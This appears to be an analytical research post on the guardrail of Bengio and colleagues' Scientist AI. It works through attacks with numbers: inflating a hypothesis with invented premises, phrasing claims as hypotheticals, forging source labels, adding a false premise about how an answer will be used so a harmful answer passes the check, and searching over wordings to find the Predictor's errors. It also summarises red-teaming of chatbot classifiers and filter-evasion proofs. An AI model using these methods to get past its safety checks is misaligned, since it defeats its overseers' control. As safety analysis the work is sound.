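For example, suppose the ten statements that raised the scheming manager's weight to one half are certain to be true if he invents the figures (A), and have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true if he doesn't. Suppose also that 99% of users would submit this list only if it were true, and 1% would submit it regardless. The probability that a user submits the list is then 1 if A is true and 0.99/1,024 + 0.01, or about 0.011, if A is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 91 instead of 1,024, so A's weight rises to 8% instead of 50%.

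Adding statements hardly helps the attacker, because the probability of the submission without A can't fall below 1%, so the ratio can't exceed 100. The twenty pointed statements from the section on improbable premises raised a hypothesis from 2^−40 to one half, but they raise it only to about one in 11 billion if the system attributes them to a user. In general, if a fraction f of users would make a claim whatever the facts, the claim supplies at most log₂(1/f) bits of evidence. This limit doesn't affect the honest shop owner, because nobody has to refuse her thirty ordinary details.

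However, the fraction f has to refer to that particular list. A user who invents details that few liars would think of is more convincing, because f is smaller and the claim can supply more bits.

Attribution also doesn't work for hypothetical questions. Someone who asks what sales would be if the shop closed on Mondays isn't claiming that it does. If the system treats the premise only as something a user wrote, it will return the ordinary forecast. So a useful system has to accept some premises as true, and a user can get it to treat suspicious facts as true by phrasing them as hypotheticals.

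As a compromise, users could mark each clause as a report or a supposition. The system would attribute the reports to their source and set the suppositions by intervention. Neither would then have the full force of an observed fact, although a user could still suppose outright that the manager cheats.

### Attacks on the labels

Attribution is only as reliable as the component that labels the text, and so far that component exists only as a list of requirements. An attacker could try to pass off a claim as a measurement or forge its source. If one user in a hundred would make a false claim but a bank would do so only one time in a million, text that appears to come from the bank can supply about 13 more bits of evidence than text from a user.

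The labeller has to interpret ordinary prose, so it may well be a language model. If so, someone could write text that misleads it, perhaps with the same methods that work on chatbots.

After Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked how the labelling would cope with an adversary who knew about it and manipulated the data. Bengio answered that the team would reserve the factual form for data they knew to be true, and record the website, author or date for the rest. He added that the model would have to estimate whether each reported claim was true. That seems like a good policy when no one is trying to deceive the model. But something still has to decide which data qualify as known facts, and an attacker would target that decision.

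A labelling mistake in the training data can spoil many answers, whereas a mistake in a query spoils a single answer. The posterior conditions on every factual observation as true, so a hypothesis that contradicts a false observation gets zero weight. Later evidence cannot restore that weight, so developers have to remove the false record and train again. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and suggest data-quality checks and more cautious answers.

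Correct labels may not be enough either. Suppose someone publishes a long, false report about the shop, and the system correctly records who published it. A user can still add the short premise that every claim in the report is true, and the system will then treat all of those claims as facts for that query.

### Short queries and no memory

Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries and make the Predictor stateless. A length limit roughly limits the evidence in many-shot prompts, where each example supplies a little, but a single short premise can supply a lot if it is very improbable. "The coin landed heads a hundred times running" has probability 2^−100 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so those eight words supply 100 bits of evidence for a two-headed coin. A short clause can also refer to a whole report and so bring in the evidence it contains. To limit the evidence,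 the system has to check what a premise implies or how improbable it is.

Statelessness doesn't help much either, because the user can copy previous answers into the next premise, as in the planning loop described earlier. The user can also learn from the answers how to write a better premise.

Suppose a user has 100 candidate clauses about the manager. Ten of them each supply 2 bits of evidence for A, and the rest supply 0.1 bits each. Ten clauses picked at random supply 2.9 bits on average. If the user first tries each clause in a separate query and sees how the answer changes, they can find the best ten, which supply 20 bits if the clauses are independent. Statelessness makes this easier, because earlier queries don't affect later ones.

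The code around the Predictor can keep records even though the Predictor can't. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to use past queries, so it might detect a hundred nearly identical questions about one manager. That works only if the system can link the questions to one person or pools the queries of all its users.

### How the guardrail decides

The designers first describe in words a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer q to the query (x, y), the Predictor estimates the probability of H in two cases, one in which the system releases q and one in which it releases nothing. The guardrail calculates the increase in the log odds:

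Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)))

Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), and c is the context in which the system judges the harm. If Δ is at least a threshold α, the system outputs "no prediction". Otherwise it outputs q.

If a release raises the probability of H from 1% to 2%, Δ is 0.70, and if it raises it from one in a million to two in a million, Δ is 0.69. The guardrail therefore measures how much a release multiplies the risk, and a harm that was going to happen anyway doesn't count against the answer.

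The rule measures everything against a refusal, so it can't count any harm that a refusal does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume withholding is the safe option. This assumption may fail when someone asks a set of related questions. If the manager asks how likely each of his three plans is to succeed and gets numbers for only two, he can infer that the third is probably the dangerous one, which may be all he needs to know. Withholding all three numbers would avoid the problem, but the guardrail would have to judge the questions as a group.

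### Assuming the premise, or only that someone asked

Bengio and colleagues say that the context c typically includes the user's premise x. A premise that distorts the answer may therefore also distort the check.

Suppose the manager wants an innocent cashier dismissed, and H is the event that an innocent employee loses their job. He asks the Predictor how likely it is that the cashier took money last week, and falsely states in the query that she has stolen before. The Predictor answers 0.9. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of dismissing her after reading this number and a 2% chance otherwise, and α is 0.5. The figures are invented, as before.

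| What the check takes as given | Probability of H if released | Probability of H if withheld | Δ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has stolen before | 5% | 0.2% | 3.3 | withheld |
| She has stolen before, and the owner waits for auditors | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | released |
| Only that a user submitted both of these claims | 25% | 1.4% | 3.2 | withheld |

In the first row, the check gives the cashier a 10% chance of being innocent, in line with the answer of 0.9. This lowers the probability of H, but by the same factor whether or not the system releases the answer, so Δ hardly changes. With a 90% chance of innocence, Δ would be 3.8. A premise that only makes the victim look guilty therefore doesn't get past the guardrail.

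The manager needs a premise about the answer's effect. In the second row, he adds that the owner never acts on a forecast until auditors confirm it. If this were true, the number would make no difference to the cashier, so the system releases it. In fact, the owner acts on the number at once.

In the third row, the check assumes only that a user submitted the query. It gives the cashier a 70% chance of being innocent and the claim about auditors a 30% chance of being true. The probability of H after a release is 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 25%, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

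The third version also seems better for hypothetical questions. If somebody asks about an imaginary town where nobody reads forecasts, a check that assumes the premise estimates the harm in that town, although the person who reads the answer lives in a real one. The 2026 definition allows a check that doesn't assume the premise, since c is whatever the surrounding code supplies, and the "release q" clause identifies the query without asserting its premise.

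However, true premises can reveal dangers. If a user truthfully reports that the owner has sworn to dismiss anyone the system accuses, a check that gives this claim only partial weight will underestimate the risk. The system could run both checks and withhold the answer if either one reaches α. It would need four harm estimates instead of two and would refuse more often, which seems acceptable.

Running both checks is less effective against a premise that exploits errors in the network, because the same network produces the answer and all four estimates. If a strange premise leads the network to underestimate one risk, it may well underestimate the other too.

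### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

Training involves chance. The network starts from random values and meets its training examples in a random order, so the same recipe could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering any query. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

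probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors come from sorting Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion.

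The theorem is simple, and the difficult claim is that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

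This is a probability over training runs, but an attacker chooses queries after training is over. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten false "safe" judgments, and the Predictor gets each one wrong independently with a probability of 1%. If the ten queries are fixed in advance, the probability that it gets all of them wrong is 10^−20. If an attacker can instead try 1,000 wordings of each query, and errors on different wordings are also independent, the probability of finding a successful wording for every query is about 99.96%. The necessary errors no longer have to coincide by chance, because the attacker can search for queries that produce them.

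Real errors on similar wordings are probably far from independent, so the attacker would do worse than this. But the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is much weaker once someone is searching for the errors.

The definition of a dangerous Predictor covers attacks, because it uses the posterior's probability of H if the system deploys the Predictor, and that probability depends on what people are likely to do with it. If the posterior predicts that thousands of people will search for errors, an ordinary Predictor with scattered mistakes might count as dangerous. R_shell would then be large, and the theorem, though still true, would guarantee very little. This doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who leave both adversarial queries and harm from uncoordinated mistakes out of scope. They suggest red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to look for dangerous Predictors in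 a band. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

### Whether the ideal posterior is safe

A perfect Predictor would make none of these errors, but it would still answer adversarial queries. It would give the scheming manager a weight of one half after ten well-chosen facts, and it would correctly identify which of his plans works. The Predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether the guardrail contains the harm from its answers.

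Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior, deployed with the guardrail, raises the log odds of H by no more than A_safe in total. They say that designers must check or assume this for each kind of harm and each way of deploying the system. An appendix uses the assumption for a simpler result, that the Predictor's risk approaches the guarded posterior's risk as training continues and therefore ends up within the limit.

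If the assumption is false, further training brings the Predictor closer to an unsafe target. The main theorem would probably not help either, because most Predictors in the lowest-loss band would be close to the posterior and therefore dangerous. R_shell would then be close to one.

The assumption could fail even if the guardrail judges every answer correctly, because α applies to each answer separately, while A_safe applies to all of them together. Suppose H has a probability of 1 in 10,000, α is 0.1, and a user asks 50 questions whose answers each raise the log odds of H by 0.09. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, the log odds rise by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 90 and brings the probability of H to about 0.9%. The step-by-step plans described earlier work this way, with each answer revealing a little information.

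Bengio and colleagues mention dividing A_safe among the answers as one remedy. If A_safe is 0.5 and the system expects to release 1,000 answers, each may use 0.0005, which is a change of 0.05% in the odds of H. A network is unlikely to estimate harm that precisely, so the guardrail would either refuse almost everything or rely on noise. Another option is a running budget that shrinks with each risky answer. An attacker can get around separate user budgets by opening several accounts, or use up a shared budget and stop the service for everyone.

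### Tests of classifiers on language models

Companies already screen chatbots in a similar way, with classifiers that block harmful exchanges. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) applied one classifier only to the prompt and another only to the answer. Developers trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that this missed some answers that look harmless without the prompt. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. They then paid people to attack several versions. Each attacker tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers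 at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small exchange classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe inside the model that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

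The probe in the last system is a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity and takes very little compute. That system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. In an estimated 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

The counts are small, so the differences between single rows are weak evidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer roughly one time in five. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The paid attackers' results also don't show the limit of what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme, with a lot of effort and automated tools, found methods that worked on all the questions for the third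 system.

The improvement supports judging an answer together with its query, as the Scientist AI's guardrail does. But the exchange classifier reads the prompt as text that somebody wrote and doesn't have to treat it as true, which is closer to the third row of the cashier table than to the second.

In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than two classifiers combined, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's scores being less correlated with the classifier's. When a Predictor checks its own answers, the two sets of estimates are highly correlated because they come from one network. These results support Lu and Bengio's recommendation to add checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

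The strength of chatbot safeguards varies greatly by developer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques on each of four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), 448 of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and 249 of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one subject area. No attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol met that threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the fuller account, adds that robustness also varies by subject. No successes in 1,500 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.2% for attacks of this kind, and is weak evidence about new kinds. FAR.AI calls the standard it tests against a floor.

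Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise all the harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. An attacker hides a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. They also proved that for at least one model, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

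Ball and colleagues apply these results to the Scientist AI as a guardrail for a more powerful agent, and conclude that it couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt. The 2025 proposal accepts that the guardrail must be as capable as the system it watches. They reply that there is then little reason to use the untrusted system. I don't find this fully convincing, because the untrusted system may be an agent that can act, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. The theorems also show that such models can exist, but the models in the proofs are contrived.

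The result about speed matters for a Predictor that checks itself. Suppose it answers a question with the slow method, in which the Explainer proposes statements and the network averages over them, but checks the answer with the network's quick estimate. A premise could then have a dangerous implication that the slow method finds and the quick check misses. Giving the check at least as much computation as the answer would close that gap, but it would at least double the computation needed for every answer.
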